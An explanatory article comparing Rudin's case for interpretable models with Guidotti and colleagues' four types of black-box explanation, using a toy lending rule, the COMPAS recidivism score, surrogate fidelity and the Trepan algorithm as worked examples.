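# Interpretable versus explainable machine learning: Rudin's distinction and Guidotti's four types of black-box explanation

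## Predictive models and why some are called black boxes

Many of the computer models that make predictions about people work in ways nobody can follow. Interpretable and explainable machine learning are two responses to this problem. The interpretable approach builds a model whose own computation a person can follow, while the explainable approach keeps the model that nobody can follow and adds a separate explanation afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that the interpretable approach should be used for high-stakes decisions, which can seriously affect a person's liberty, health, money or safety. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) sorted existing methods into four groups by the problem each one solves.

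### Features, labels and accuracy

Suppose a lender records three yes/no facts about every loan applicant: whether the applicant has high debt, whether there is a late payment on file, and whether the applicant's credit history is short. Each fact holds for half of all applicants, independently of the other two, so all eight combinations of answers are equally common. The lender's model predicts that an applicant will default when at least two of the three facts hold, and the lender denies the loan if the model predicts default. The lender therefore turns down half of its applicants.

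| Facts present | Combinations | Share of applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/8 | Approve |
| One | 3 | 3/8 | Approve |
| Two | 3 | 3/8 | Deny |
| Three | 1 | 1/8 | Deny |

In machine learning, the three facts are called features, the information used to make a prediction. The label is what the model predicts, here whether a borrower repays or defaults. A classifier is a model that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels. Guidotti and colleagues write it as a function *b* that takes a record *x* and returns a predicted label *b*(*x*). If each fact counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the lender's classifier is *b*(*x*) = "default" when *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 2, and "repay" otherwise.

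A person could have written that rule by hand, but in machine learning an algorithm finds it. The algorithm receives training data, a collection of past cases with their features and known labels, and returns a function, the model, that fits those cases well. A flexible enough function can simply memorise the training cases, so a good fit doesn't show that it will predict new cases well. Developers therefore hold back a second collection, the test data, and run the finished model on it. The model's accuracy is the share of test cases for which its prediction matches the true label, so a model that predicts 850 of 1,000 test cases correctly has an accuracy of 85%.

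If nine in ten borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 90% accurate but useless to a lender. A model can also score well for a bad reason. Rudin cites a medical team who noticed that their neural network was picking up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which describes the equipment rather than the patient's condition. Test data from the same hospitals would contain the same word, so a test score may not reveal the fault, and somebody has to check what information the model is using.

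### Four families of model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The lender's rule is a linear model in which each fact adds one point and reaching two points leads to a denial. Logistic regression, a common version for yes/no labels, converts the sum into a probability.

A decision tree assigns a label through a sequence of questions, where each answer determines the next question. The lender's tree could start with debt, then move to late payments, and use the credit history only when the first two answers differ. Each path from the first question to a label can be read as an if-then rule.

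A tree ensemble trains many decision trees on different parts of the data and combines their predictions. Three one-question trees combined by majority vote reproduce the lender's rule exactly.

A neural network passes the features through layers of connected units. Each unit combines the weighted signals that reach it and sends the result onward. Training adjusts the weights. The lender's rule would need only one unit, whereas a deep neural network has several layers of units between input and output.

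So all four families can express the same small rule, and a model's family does not determine whether a person can follow it. According to Guidotti and colleagues, researchers generally accept linear models, decision trees and sets of rules as understandable. But they usually measure how understandable a particular model is by its size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. A tree with hundreds of questions is hard for anyone to follow. Ensembles and neural networks in practical use are usually large because their predictive power comes from combining many parts.

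### Two kinds of black box

Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary, meaning that its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are the standard example of the first kind. Some models are both. The lender's rule is simple enough for a child to apply, but it would still be a black box of the second kind if the lender refused to disclose it.

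The distinction matters because complexity and secrecy limit outsiders in different ways. When a complicated model is open to inspection, outsiders know its input variables and its form, and they can study its parts and run it on any input they like. But they don't understand the model, and even with every weight of a neural network they may be unable to say why it turned down one applicant. Outsiders would understand a simple but secret model at once if they could see its formula. But they may not even be able to test it on cases of their own choosing, and then they depend on whatever the owner publishes and whatever past scores come to light.

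A secret model is easier to reconstruct if outsiders can see its outputs. Anyone who could submit made-up applications to the lender would need only eight to learn the whole rule. With thirty yes/no features, there are more than a billion combinations, but an outsider who knew that the model was a weighted sum and could see the sum would need only thirty-one queries, one with every feature absent and one with each feature present alone. Rudin points out that the owner of a secret model therefore has a reason to make it complicated, since a sparse one is too easy to reconstruct.

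The same point limits much of the research on explanation. The most common approach that Guidotti and colleagues found is to query the black box with many inputs, record its outputs and build an explanation from them. They note that an investigator may not be free to query the model at will or may not know all of its features, but they set both complications aside because the literature offered too little on either. A defendant or a loan applicant usually faces both problems, while a company's own engineers face neither.

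### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the proprietary model that comes up most often in this debate. It scores the risk that a person will commit a new offence, known as recidivism. The American company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998 according to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), or in 1996 according to equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, a later account of a successor product. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile* lists COMPAS as having 137 items and taking 60 minutes, with an interview.

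The software computes a raw score from the answers, then converts it to a score from 1 to 10 by ranking it against a reference group of other offenders. A person with a 4 is rated riskier than 30% of the group and less risky than 60% of it. Scores from 1 to 4 typically count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Courts and prison systems across the United States use these scores in bail and parole decisions. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, puts the number of jurisdictions in the hundreds; the New Mexico jail in that study uses COMPAS to assign custody levels. It can be hard even to find out where the tool is used. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's corrections department gave most inmates recidivism scores, some from COMPAS, while telling the state's technology department that it used no high-risk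 automation. After the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) appeared, Hoodline (2026) reported that the corrections department confirmed using COMPAS for rehabilitation plans and parole supervision.

How many inputs the model has is a matter of dispute. Rudin writes of more than 130 factors. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a statement from 2018, the risk assessment has only six inputs, and the great majority of the 137 items serve to assess a person's needs. Much of the gap comes from counting at different levels. The company's guide prints a formula for the score that predicts violent offences. It is a weighted sum, which in shorter symbols reads:

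*V* = −*w*₁*A* − *w*₂*F* + *w*₃*H* + *w*₄*E* + *w*₅*N*

Here *A* is the person's current age and *F* the age at first arrest; a higher value of either lowers the score. *H* measures past violence, *E* problems with vocation and education, and *N* past failures to comply with supervision; higher values of these raise the score. The guide does not give the values of the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₅. Three of the five inputs are subscales that draw on questionnaire items, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137 questionnaire items. "More than 130 inputs" therefore describes the questionnaire, not this score. The offence that brought the person to court is not an input; Northpointe's research had found that it did not help to predict later violence in general.

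Rudin also describes COMPAS as designed by experts, not by a machine-learning algorithm. That fits the questionnaire and the scales better than the weights. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, the size of each weight reflects how strongly the input was associated with new offences in Northpointe's study data, and in 2020 the company's representatives described the model as a logistic regression on a few transformed features. If that is right, COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, and a judge who could see the weights could follow the model.

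Outsiders have recovered part of the COMPAS model. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) used scores from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had released with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its study of racial bias in the tool. They reasoned that only the age terms of the printed formula remain for somebody with no earlier arrests and the lowest value on every subscale. If age enters the formula as printed, the lowest score at each age should fall in a straight line as age rises.

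In Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction, Northpointe's violence score falls with age along a bent line rather than a straight one. It drops by about 0.205 points per year up to roughly age 22, about eight times the rate of 0.025 points per year after 48. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners and that the transformation of variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the company does transform age before weighting it.

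The finding is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. It rests on 92 people whom the researchers believed to have the lowest possible values on everything except age. They could not fully check this because they had none of the twelve items behind the vocation and education subscale. They recovered the approximate shape of one term, in one county, because journalists had published thousands of scores. They could not recover the other weights, which Severson still describes as proprietary in 2026.

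People scored by COMPAS do not have full access to its variables, logic and scoring, though Northpointe says every agency using it does. Rudin and colleagues note, citing *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), that a Wisconsin presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a notice that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs the factors.

### How the field developed

Researchers were trying to explain black boxes before the dispute over COMPAS. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues lists a 1994 method by Craven and colleagues for extracting rules from a neural network, and their 1996 program Trepan, which queries a network and grows a decision tree that imitates it. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman published the "Two Cultures" paper, which Rudin revisits in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Breiman contrasted "data models", which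 describe how the data arose, with "algorithmic models", which aim only to predict well, and argued that accurate prediction usually requires the more complex kind. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in August 2016. The Guidotti survey followed in 2018. Rudin presented a first version of *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* at a workshop that year and published the full paper in 2019.

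## Rudin's distinction and Guidotti's four problems

In 2018, Rudin divided research on interpretable and explainable machine learning into two parts, and a survey by Guidotti's group divided it into four. The two divisions nearly coincide, but they rest on different ideas of what "interpretable" means.

### An interpretable model and an explanation

An interpretable model, in Rudin's sense, is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or agrees with what people know about the domain. A lender could require that more debt never lower the predicted risk, which is a monotonicity constraint. Other constraints limit how many features a model uses, make its score a sum of separate effects, or require it to obey the laws of physics.

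"Explanation" most commonly refers to a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. It describes the model rather than the world, so it may correctly describe how a lender's model gives people lower scores for late payments without showing that late payments lead to default. Even in this limited sense, Rudin finds the word misleading and would rather call many of these products "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

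Rudin uses the word "explanation" loosely. She also writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations", which involve no second model. Her distinction therefore depends on whether the explanation is the computation that produced the decision or an account that a separate procedure produced afterwards, not on whether somebody receives an explanation.

Rudin argues that interpretability cannot have a single definition because it depends on the domain. For tables of meaningful features, sparse models, which use few features, are usually easier to understand because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. For photographs, a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. A network that identifies a bird by comparing its parts with typical parts of known species comes closer to how experts justify their identifications. Rudin points out that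 predictive performance also has many measures, and researchers choose among them to suit the problem.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the definition into a search for the best model *f* in some class of models, given *n* training cases *z*₁ to *z*ₙ:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ Loss(*f*, *z*ᵢ) + *C* × Penalty(*f*), subject to Constraint(*f*)

The first term is the average error on the training cases. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to follow, and the constant *C* sets how much error the developer would accept in return for one that is easier to follow. The constraint rules out some models.

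Suppose the class is decision trees, the penalty counts leaves (the end points where a tree assigns a label) and *C* is 0.01. A tree with 5 leaves and 15% error scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. A tree with 20 leaves and 12% error scores 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, so the search selects the smaller tree. An extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point.

People still have to decide what the penalty in the formula should measure, which is the hardest choice. Rudin and colleagues concede that even the model that scores best may not be interpretable enough to use. They have found it useful to produce many candidate models and let domain experts choose among them, because the experts' reasons help refine the measure.

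Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models, where people understand how all the variables jointly relate to each other, to models with one light constraint, such as a risk score that must rise with debt. A large neural network can satisfy that constraint, but the lender would then know that more debt raises the score and little else about how the network reached it.

This breadth weakens her case a little. She argues that accurate interpretable models often exist for high-stakes problems, and a looser definition of "interpretable" makes that claim easier to satisfy. A network with only a monotonicity constraint does not let people check a decision step by step, so it is hard to see why her argument should cover it. Rudin and colleagues are more careful in the 2021 paper, where they separate fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially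 interpretable ones. They prefer fully interpretable models for most problems with tabular data.

### The four problems in symbols

Guidotti and colleagues first divide the problems by what the researcher starts with. A researcher with a finished black box has to reverse engineer it, which means reconstructing an explanation from its decisions. A researcher with only training data can design a readable model instead. Reverse engineering comes in three versions, and designing a readable model is the fourth problem.

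In Guidotti et al.'s notation, *b* is the black box, *D* is a dataset of labeled records, and *x* is a single record. The letter *f* stands for whatever procedure the researcher applies, and *c* for a comprehensible predictor, a model that people can understand. The subscript *g* means global (about the whole model), and *l* means local (about one prediction).

| Problem | In symbols | In words |
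|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | *f*(*b*, *D*) = c_g | Produce a readable model that imitates the whole black box |
| Outcome explanation | *f*(*b*, *D*) = c_l, with an explanation *e* for record *x* | Produce a readable model that gives the reason for one prediction |
| Inspection | *f*(*b*, *D*) = *v* | Produce a visual representation *v* of the black box's behaviour |
| Transparent design | L_c(*D*) = *c* | Apply a learning procedure L_c to the data and obtain a readable model directly |

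For model and outcome explanation, another function, ε, turns the readable model into the explanation a person sees. In the global case, ε_g(c_g) = *E*, where *E* is a set of explanations such as a list of rules. In the local case, ε_l(*b*, c_l, *x*) = *e*, where *e* is a single explanation for the record *x*.

The four problems can produce quite different results for the lender in the opening example, who denies a loan when at least two of three facts hold: high debt, a late payment, and a short credit history. Suppose the lender keeps the rule secret but answers queries. To solve the model explanation problem, someone could query all eight combinations of these facts and build a decision tree that reproduces every decision.

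An outcome explanation would start from one person, such as an applicant with high debt, a late payment and a long credit history. It might return the local rule "deny if there is high debt and a late payment". That rule matches the lender's decision for this applicant and for anyone who differs in only one of those facts. It can fail for people who differ in more than one fact. For example, the lender denies people who have a short history and either high debt or a late payment, but the local rule would approve those who have only one of the two.

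An inspection might produce a chart showing that the lender denies one in four applicants without high debt and three in four with it. The chart is correct, but nobody could recover the lender's rule from it. Transparent design would mean ignoring that rule and learning a new one from data on past borrowers, including whether they repaid or defaulted. The new rule might well differ from the lender's.

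Six months later, in the journal version of the survey, Guidotti and colleagues revised these definitions to c_g = *f*(*b*, *X*), c_l = *f*(*b*, *x*) and *r* = *f*(*b*, *X*). The set of records *X* no longer needs true labels. It can be the black box's training data, or it can be empty, in which case the procedure has to generate records. An outcome explanation now starts from the record *x* itself, which suits methods that build a new local model for each record. Inspection now returns a visual or verbal representation *r* of a specific property of the black box, such as its sensitivity to one feature. This separates inspection from model explanation more clearly, since only model explanation has to produce a readable imitation of the whole black box.

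### Fidelity and accuracy

A readable model that imitates a black box is a surrogate model, and it has two different scores. If *y* is the true label of a test record *x*, then:

accuracy of *c* = share of test records for which *c*(*x*) = *y*

fidelity of *c* = share of test records for which *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)

Measuring fidelity therefore means treating the black box's predictions as the true labels. Suppose there are two possible labels and 1,000 test records, the black box is right about 850 of them, and the surrogate agrees with the black box on 750. The surrogate's fidelity is then 75%, but its accuracy could be anything from 60% to 90%.

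If all 150 of the black box's mistakes fall among the 250 disagreements, the surrogate gets those 150 right and the other 100 wrong. It is then right about 900 records, which makes it more accurate than the black box. If none of the mistakes fall there, the surrogate repeats all 150 and adds 250 of its own, which leaves 600 right. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would have the same accuracy as the black box, because it would repeat every mistake.

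Fidelity also does not measure how the black box reached its outputs. A surrogate can match those outputs while using quite different features, in which case it is not faithful, meaning that it does not describe what the black box computes. Much of Rudin's case against explanations rests on this difference between matching a model's outputs and describing its computation.

A transparent model trained on real outcomes can be measured for accuracy but not for fidelity, because it does not imitate another model. Guidotti and colleagues still list fidelity among the properties an interpretable model should have, which suggests that they often have surrogates in mind when they call a model interpretable.

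### Where the two divisions meet

Rudin's distinction almost exactly matches the survey's distinction between design and reverse engineering. Interpretable models in her sense come from transparent design. Solving the other three problems produces post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure generates for a black box after training.

Only model explanation strictly fits Rudin's 2018 definition of an explanation. An outcome explanation replicates the black box only for one prediction or a small neighbourhood of similar cases. An inspection need not replicate it, since the result can be a chart, which makes no predictions. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues described explainable AI broadly enough to cover all three, as explaining a black box with "an approximation model, derivatives, variable importance measures, or other statistics".

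Rudin and Guidotti and colleagues differ more in their vocabulary than in the divisions they draw. Guidotti and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human understands. In the first version of their survey, a comprehensible predictor is one for which "a global or a local explanation" is available. Taken literally, this makes a neural network comprehensible once one of its predictions has a good explanation, and the survey does call such a prediction locally interpretable. In Rudin's terms, the network is still a black box because the explanation has not changed it.

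Guidotti and colleagues are stricter in the journal version, where they require that people can understand the predictor's own internal processing. But they still use *c* for both surrogates and transparent models, and they still describe all four problems as ways to open the black box, although transparent design involves no black box.

Rudin complained that she had yet to find one recent review that recognised "the chasm between interpretability and explainability". Her paper does not cite the survey by Guidotti's group, and the complaint is only partly fair to it, since the survey's main split is the one she wants. But the survey lacks her order of preference. It helps researchers find a method for whichever problem they already have, and does not address whether a transparent model could have replaced the black box.

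The survey's coverage also supports a later complaint by Rudin and colleagues that taxonomies of the field miss large parts of the work on interpretable models. Only 12 of the 54 methods in the first version's main table come under transparent design. None of the 12 produces a scoring system, a short table of points that can be added up by hand, although Rudin reports that physicians have developed hundreds of them.

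Whether a model is an explanation or an interpretable model also depends on its use as well as its form. Guidotti and colleagues note that REFNE, a 2003 program that extracts rules from a group of neural networks, can serve as an ordinary method for learning rules. If a hospital makes decisions with the networks and uses the rules to account for them, the rules are an explanation in Rudin's sense. They become an interpretable model if the hospital stops using the networks and makes decisions with the rules instead, and their fidelity to the networks then no longer matters.

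### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already argued that "interpretability" covers several separate ideas, and that a claim about it means little until its author says which one they mean. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Guidotti's group later treated post-hoc interpretability as another name for reverse engineering. Lipton divides transparency into three forms.

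A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for a single prediction, and the two can differ greatly. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, while deep learning offers no such guarantee.

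Lipton's terms help describe the middle of Rudin's spectrum. Rudin's fully transparent models are simulatable. An additive model calculates its score by summing separate curves, usually one per feature. It can be decomposable even if it has too many curves for anyone to add up in their head. A neural network with only a monotonicity constraint is neither simulatable nor decomposable.

Rudin's definitions and the survey's both concern the finished model, so neither covers algorithmic transparency. That seems reasonable for decisions about people, because an applicant learns nothing about a denial from a proof that training had one solution. The proof may still reassure engineers who have to retrain the model automatically on new data.

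According to Lipton, a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. People have none of the three kinds of transparency. They explain their decisions post hoc, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision.

### Four hard cases

A balanced decision tree with 4,096 leaves needs only twelve yes/no questions to classify each applicant, because 2^12 = 4,096. Anyone can follow a single prediction, but the whole tree is too large to take in, so in the survey's terms it is locally but not globally interpretable. The formal definitions set no limit on size, but Guidotti and colleagues added a warning in the journal version that trees, rules and linear models are only interpretable at sizes people can manage.

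Rudin's definitions conflict here. The 2021 paper counts the choice of a decision tree as an interpretability constraint, so the large tree is constrained in form. But the whole tree is too complicated for anybody to comprehend, which makes it a black box. A model with a constrained form is therefore interpretable only if people can follow it.

**A linear model with thousands of features** is harder to follow than the large tree, because every feature with a non-zero weight enters every prediction. A lender could show an applicant the five largest contributions, but the other features may together outweigh them. For example, if each of the five adds 0.5 to the score, they add 2.5 in total, but 4,995 other features that contribute −0.001 on average subtract about 5.

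The model may still be decomposable, since each weight seems to show how strongly one feature counts. Lipton warns that these meanings are fragile. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people get vaccinated more often and the model has no measure of frailty, vaccination stands in for it and can receive a weight that raises the predicted risk. Once the model includes age and immunity, the weight may change sign. With thousands of features, nobody can keep track of which ones stand in for others.

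Rudin writes that, according to its documentation, the COMPAS recidivism score would be an interpretable model if it were not proprietary. In her scheme, a model can therefore be both constrained in form and a black box, as COMPAS is.

The first version of the survey describes a black box as a model whose reasoning humans cannot understand, which does not clearly cover a simple model that is kept secret. In the journal version, Guidotti and colleagues include models whose internals are "unknown to the observer". Whether a model is a black box then depends on the observer. COMPAS, for example, is a black box to the defendant but transparent to staff at the company that developed it.

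The owner could publish the formula, but none of the four problems describes this obvious remedy. If the formula stays secret, outsiders have to reverse-engineer it or train a replacement. Reverse engineering requires methods that use only inputs and outputs, which the survey calls generalisable. Outsiders cannot use methods that rely on the internals of one type of model, such as the trees in an ensemble, because they cannot see inside.

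Rudin discusses a credit model that denies a loan if any one of its conditions holds, for instance "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The model might contain hundreds of conditions and fill several pages, but a rejected client needs to see only one that applies, because it is enough on its own for a denial. Rudin accepts the model as interpretable even though each explanation covers only part of it. It also fits the survey's definition of transparent design, which allows a model that is only locally interpretable.

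The explanation here is part of the model, so it is faithful. But it works only for denials, because Rudin assumes that the lender doesn't have to justify approvals. To explain an approval, the lender would have to go through every condition and show that none holds.

One condition may also leave out what a rejected applicant most wants to know. The lender's three-fact rule can be written as three conditions: high debt with a late payment, high debt with a short history, or a late payment with a short history. An applicant with all three facts meets all three conditions. If the lender shows only "high debt and a late payment", the applicant may pay off the debt and still be denied, because the late payment and short history remain.

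Order also matters in a rule list, which is read from top to bottom until a rule fits, whereas each rule in a rule set stands on its own. Guidotti and colleagues point out that readers cannot interpret a rule in a list independently of the rules before it. The 200th rule applies only to people who match none of the first 199, so even the explanation for one person may be long.

### How well the survey's own sorting holds up

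The tables in the survey show that the boundaries between the problems are hard to apply. Integrated gradients is a feature attribution method that gives each input feature a number for its share in one prediction of a neural network. Guidotti and colleagues file it under inspection, although they describe its purpose as attributing a prediction to input features. They file DeepLIFT, which also attributes the predictions of neural networks to features, under outcome explanation. A reader who wanted to explain single decisions and consulted only the outcome explanation table would therefore miss integrated gradients.

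The formal definitions do not make clear where integrated gradients belongs. It concerns a single record, as outcome explanation requires, but it does not build a local predictor c_l from which to read the explanation. Many methods that highlight the important regions of an image do not build one either. The survey still classes those methods as outcome explanation by treating the highlighted regions as the local predictor, and it could have classed integrated gradients the same way.

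Guidotti and colleagues classify a 2017 method by Tolomei and colleagues as model explanation, although it explains one case at a time. The method examines the trees inside an ensemble and recommends changes to a record that would turn a negative prediction into a positive one. This is a counterfactual explanation, a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Guidotti and colleagues call the recommendations the method's global predictor, although a recommendation cannot be used to predict outcomes for other records. They classify their own method LORE, which also produces counterfactual rules, as outcome explanation.

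TreeView is another doubtful case. Guidotti and colleagues list it under inspection, but they describe it as approximating a neural network with a surrogate decision tree, which fits the definition of model explanation.

These cases all lie within reverse engineering, so they don't affect Rudin's distinction, but two others do. The first version of the survey puts a 2010 method based on game theory under transparent design, even though it explains individual predictions of any black box. The journal version moves what appears to be the same method to outcome explanation. Both versions put the additive models from a 2013 paper by Lou and colleagues under model explanation, as a tool for interpreting other models, while Rudin cites the same paper as an example of a model that is interpretable by construction. Which label fits an additive model depends largely on whether its curves make the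 predictions themselves or only describe a model that does.

Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They place inspection somewhere between the other two explanation problems and say that some outcome explanation methods could equally appear under inspection. The journal version lists three methods under two problems each. The four definitions still help readers ask what a method takes in and returns, but a method's place in the tables is weak evidence of what it does.

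### Later attempts to settle the terms

Three years later, Guidotti's group switched to sorting methods by the type of explanation they return, in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021). This resolves some of the awkward cases, since integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both return a number for each feature, and LORE and Tolomei's method both return changes to the input. But it cannot capture Rudin's distinction, because a surrogate tree and a transparent tree have the same form even though only the surrogate approximates a black box.

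Rudin and colleagues moved further from the survey's scheme in the same year, insisting that interpretable machine learning is not a subset of explainable AI. They trace the term "XAI" to around 2016 and its methods to earlier work on approximating black boxes, while research on interpretable models goes back to the expert systems of the 1950s. In their view, the two also differ technically, because an explanation has to approximate one function, the black box, and generally loses something, while somebody who builds an interpretable model can choose from all the models that fit the data about equally well.

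Many researchers have not adopted the distinction. *GFGE*, an October 2026 paper that tries to unify explanation methods, finds no consensus and describes three positions. Some researchers treat interpretability as the basis of explainability, because a transparent model can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable, but that some interpretable models give no valid explanation. A third group uses the words interchangeably.

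Rudin's view that interpretable models provide their own explanations fits the first position. The second position requires more of an explanation, often that it identify causes. Anybody can follow the lender's rule, but it would not meet that requirement because it does not show that a short credit history causes default. This does not contradict Rudin, who says that by "explanation" she means an explanation of the model, not of the world.

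In practice, people often use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes an interpretable model as one whose working is plain from its structure, and explainability as the ability of a model or its surrogate to give explicit reasons, but then uses the two words interchangeably. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners from industry and academia said that the terms could replace each other. The sample is too small to estimate how common that view is, but it shows that people in the field cannot assume a shared meaning.

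Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, suggest treating interpretability and explainability as deliberate modelling choices rather than inherent properties of a model. This fits Rudin's definition well, since somebody has to choose the constraints before training. But they also describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of patterns a model can capture. Rudin accepts that constraints take effort to design and satisfy, but denies that they generally make a model less accurate.

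## Imitating a whole model with a simpler one

The usual way to solve what Guidotti and colleagues call the model explanation problem is to train a global surrogate, which imitates the whole black box. In most methods, an investigator collects or generates a set of records, runs them through the black box and uses its outputs as labels. A learning algorithm then fits a decision tree, a set of rules or another readable model to those labels. Finally, the investigator measures the surrogate's fidelity on new records. These steps don't require true outcomes, so a lender can include rejected applicants without knowing whether they would have repaid.

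Like test data, the records in the last step must be kept out of the surrogate's training. They should also resemble the cases that matter. A surrogate that agrees with a lender's model on 95% of ordinary applicants may still disagree with it on most of the unusual ones.

### Fidelity depends on the form of the surrogate

The lender's rule denies a loan when at least two of the three facts hold. The smallest useful tree checks only for high debt and denies everyone who has it. It wrongly denies the applicant whose only problem is debt and wrongly approves the one with a late payment and a short history but no high debt. It matches the rule in the other six of eight cases, so its fidelity is 75%.

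Adding a second level of questions does not raise the tree's fidelity. Of the four combinations with high debt, the lender denies three and approves one. Any further question splits these four into two pairs, one of which contains the approval and a denial, so the tree gets one of them wrong. The same happens among the four combinations without high debt. Fidelity reaches 8/8 only with a third level. The resulting tree has six leaves and asks about credit history when the first two answers differ.

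The rule "one point for each fact, deny at two" also reaches 8/8 and fits on one line. So a small tree's low fidelity doesn't show that the black box is complicated, since another readable form might match it easily.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) sets a design goal with the same form as Rudin and colleagues' formula for interpretable models, but defines error as disagreement with the black box. The six-leaf tree gains 25 percentage points of fidelity over the two-leaf tree by adding four leaves, so it is better only if the investigator would accept a gain of less than 6.25 points for each extra leaf.

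### Trepan

Eight queries are enough for the loan example, but fifty features have too many combinations to query them all. Ordinary tree algorithms also run short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the remaining records, leaving only a few for the lowest questions. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 program Trepan, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, addresses this shortage by using the neural network as an oracle to label new examples wherever the tree needs them.

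Trepan first replaces the training records' true labels with the network's predictions. It then grows the tree from the top, expanding the leaf with the highest reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of records that arrive at the leaf. For example, it expands a leaf with 10% of the records and 50% fidelity (a score of 0.05) before one with 40% of the records and 90% fidelity (0.04).

In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 records to choose each question. If only 30 training records reach a leaf, Trepan generates the other 970. Each generated record has to fit the answers on the path to that leaf, such as "high debt" and "no late payment". Trepan draws the other features at random, according to how common each value is in the training data, and the network labels the record. Because Trepan draws each feature separately, some records may combine values that never occur together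 in real life, and the tree can end up with unnecessary questions about them.

Trepan's tests can be more complex than those in most decision trees. It uses *m*-of-*n* tests, which check whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. It starts with the best single condition, then adds conditions one at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. It compares candidate tests by gain ratio, which is how much a test reduces uncertainty about the label, divided by a measure of how finely the test splits the records.

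In the loan example, "high debt" has a gain ratio of 0.19. Requiring both high debt and a late payment raises it to 0.38. Adding the short history while keeping *m* at two gives "at least two of the three", which separates all denials from all approvals and has a gain ratio of 1. Trepan's search would therefore find the lender's rule as a single question.

Trepan stops expanding a leaf once it is confident that the network gives nearly all records there the same answer. Craven and Shavlik set this at 95% confidence that at least 95% of records agree. They also limited each tree to 15 questions, and tested the program on four tasks:

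| Task | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Accuracy of a tree trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% |

The last column shows C4.5, a standard tree algorithm. Trepan's trees were more accurate on all four tasks, and significantly so on all but the promoter task, even though they learned from the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. This is probably because Trepan could get an unlimited number of labels. Its trees also had fewer questions, averaging 10 on the protein-coding DNA task compared with 155 for C4.5. But the questions were longer, and on the promoter task Trepan's trees had about 24 conditions, compared with 11 for C4.5.

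The fidelity figures need a baseline, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. On the promoter task, a network and a tree with these accuracies would agree on about 80% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. The measured agreement was only a little higher, at 85.7%, so anyone who used the tree to predict the network's answers would be wrong in about one case in seven. The figures also imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in nearly 6% of all cases, and that the reverse was true in nearly 9%. On heart disease, unrelated mistakes would give 72% agreement, far below the measured 94.1%, so that tree does follow its network.

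### Using the model's internals

Trepan needs only the network's outputs, so it would work on any black box that accepts queries. Other methods use the internals of one type of model, and Guidotti and colleagues describe several for tree ensembles. Many of the hundreds of trees in a forest differ by only a few questions, so a 1998 method by Chipman and colleagues groups similar trees and presents one from each group. Deng's inTrees (2014) collects the if-then rules inside an ensemble, prunes them and keeps the simplest and best supported. Gibbons and colleagues (2013) instead used a forest only to label a very large artificial dataset, then trained one tree on it and cut that tree to a readable depth.

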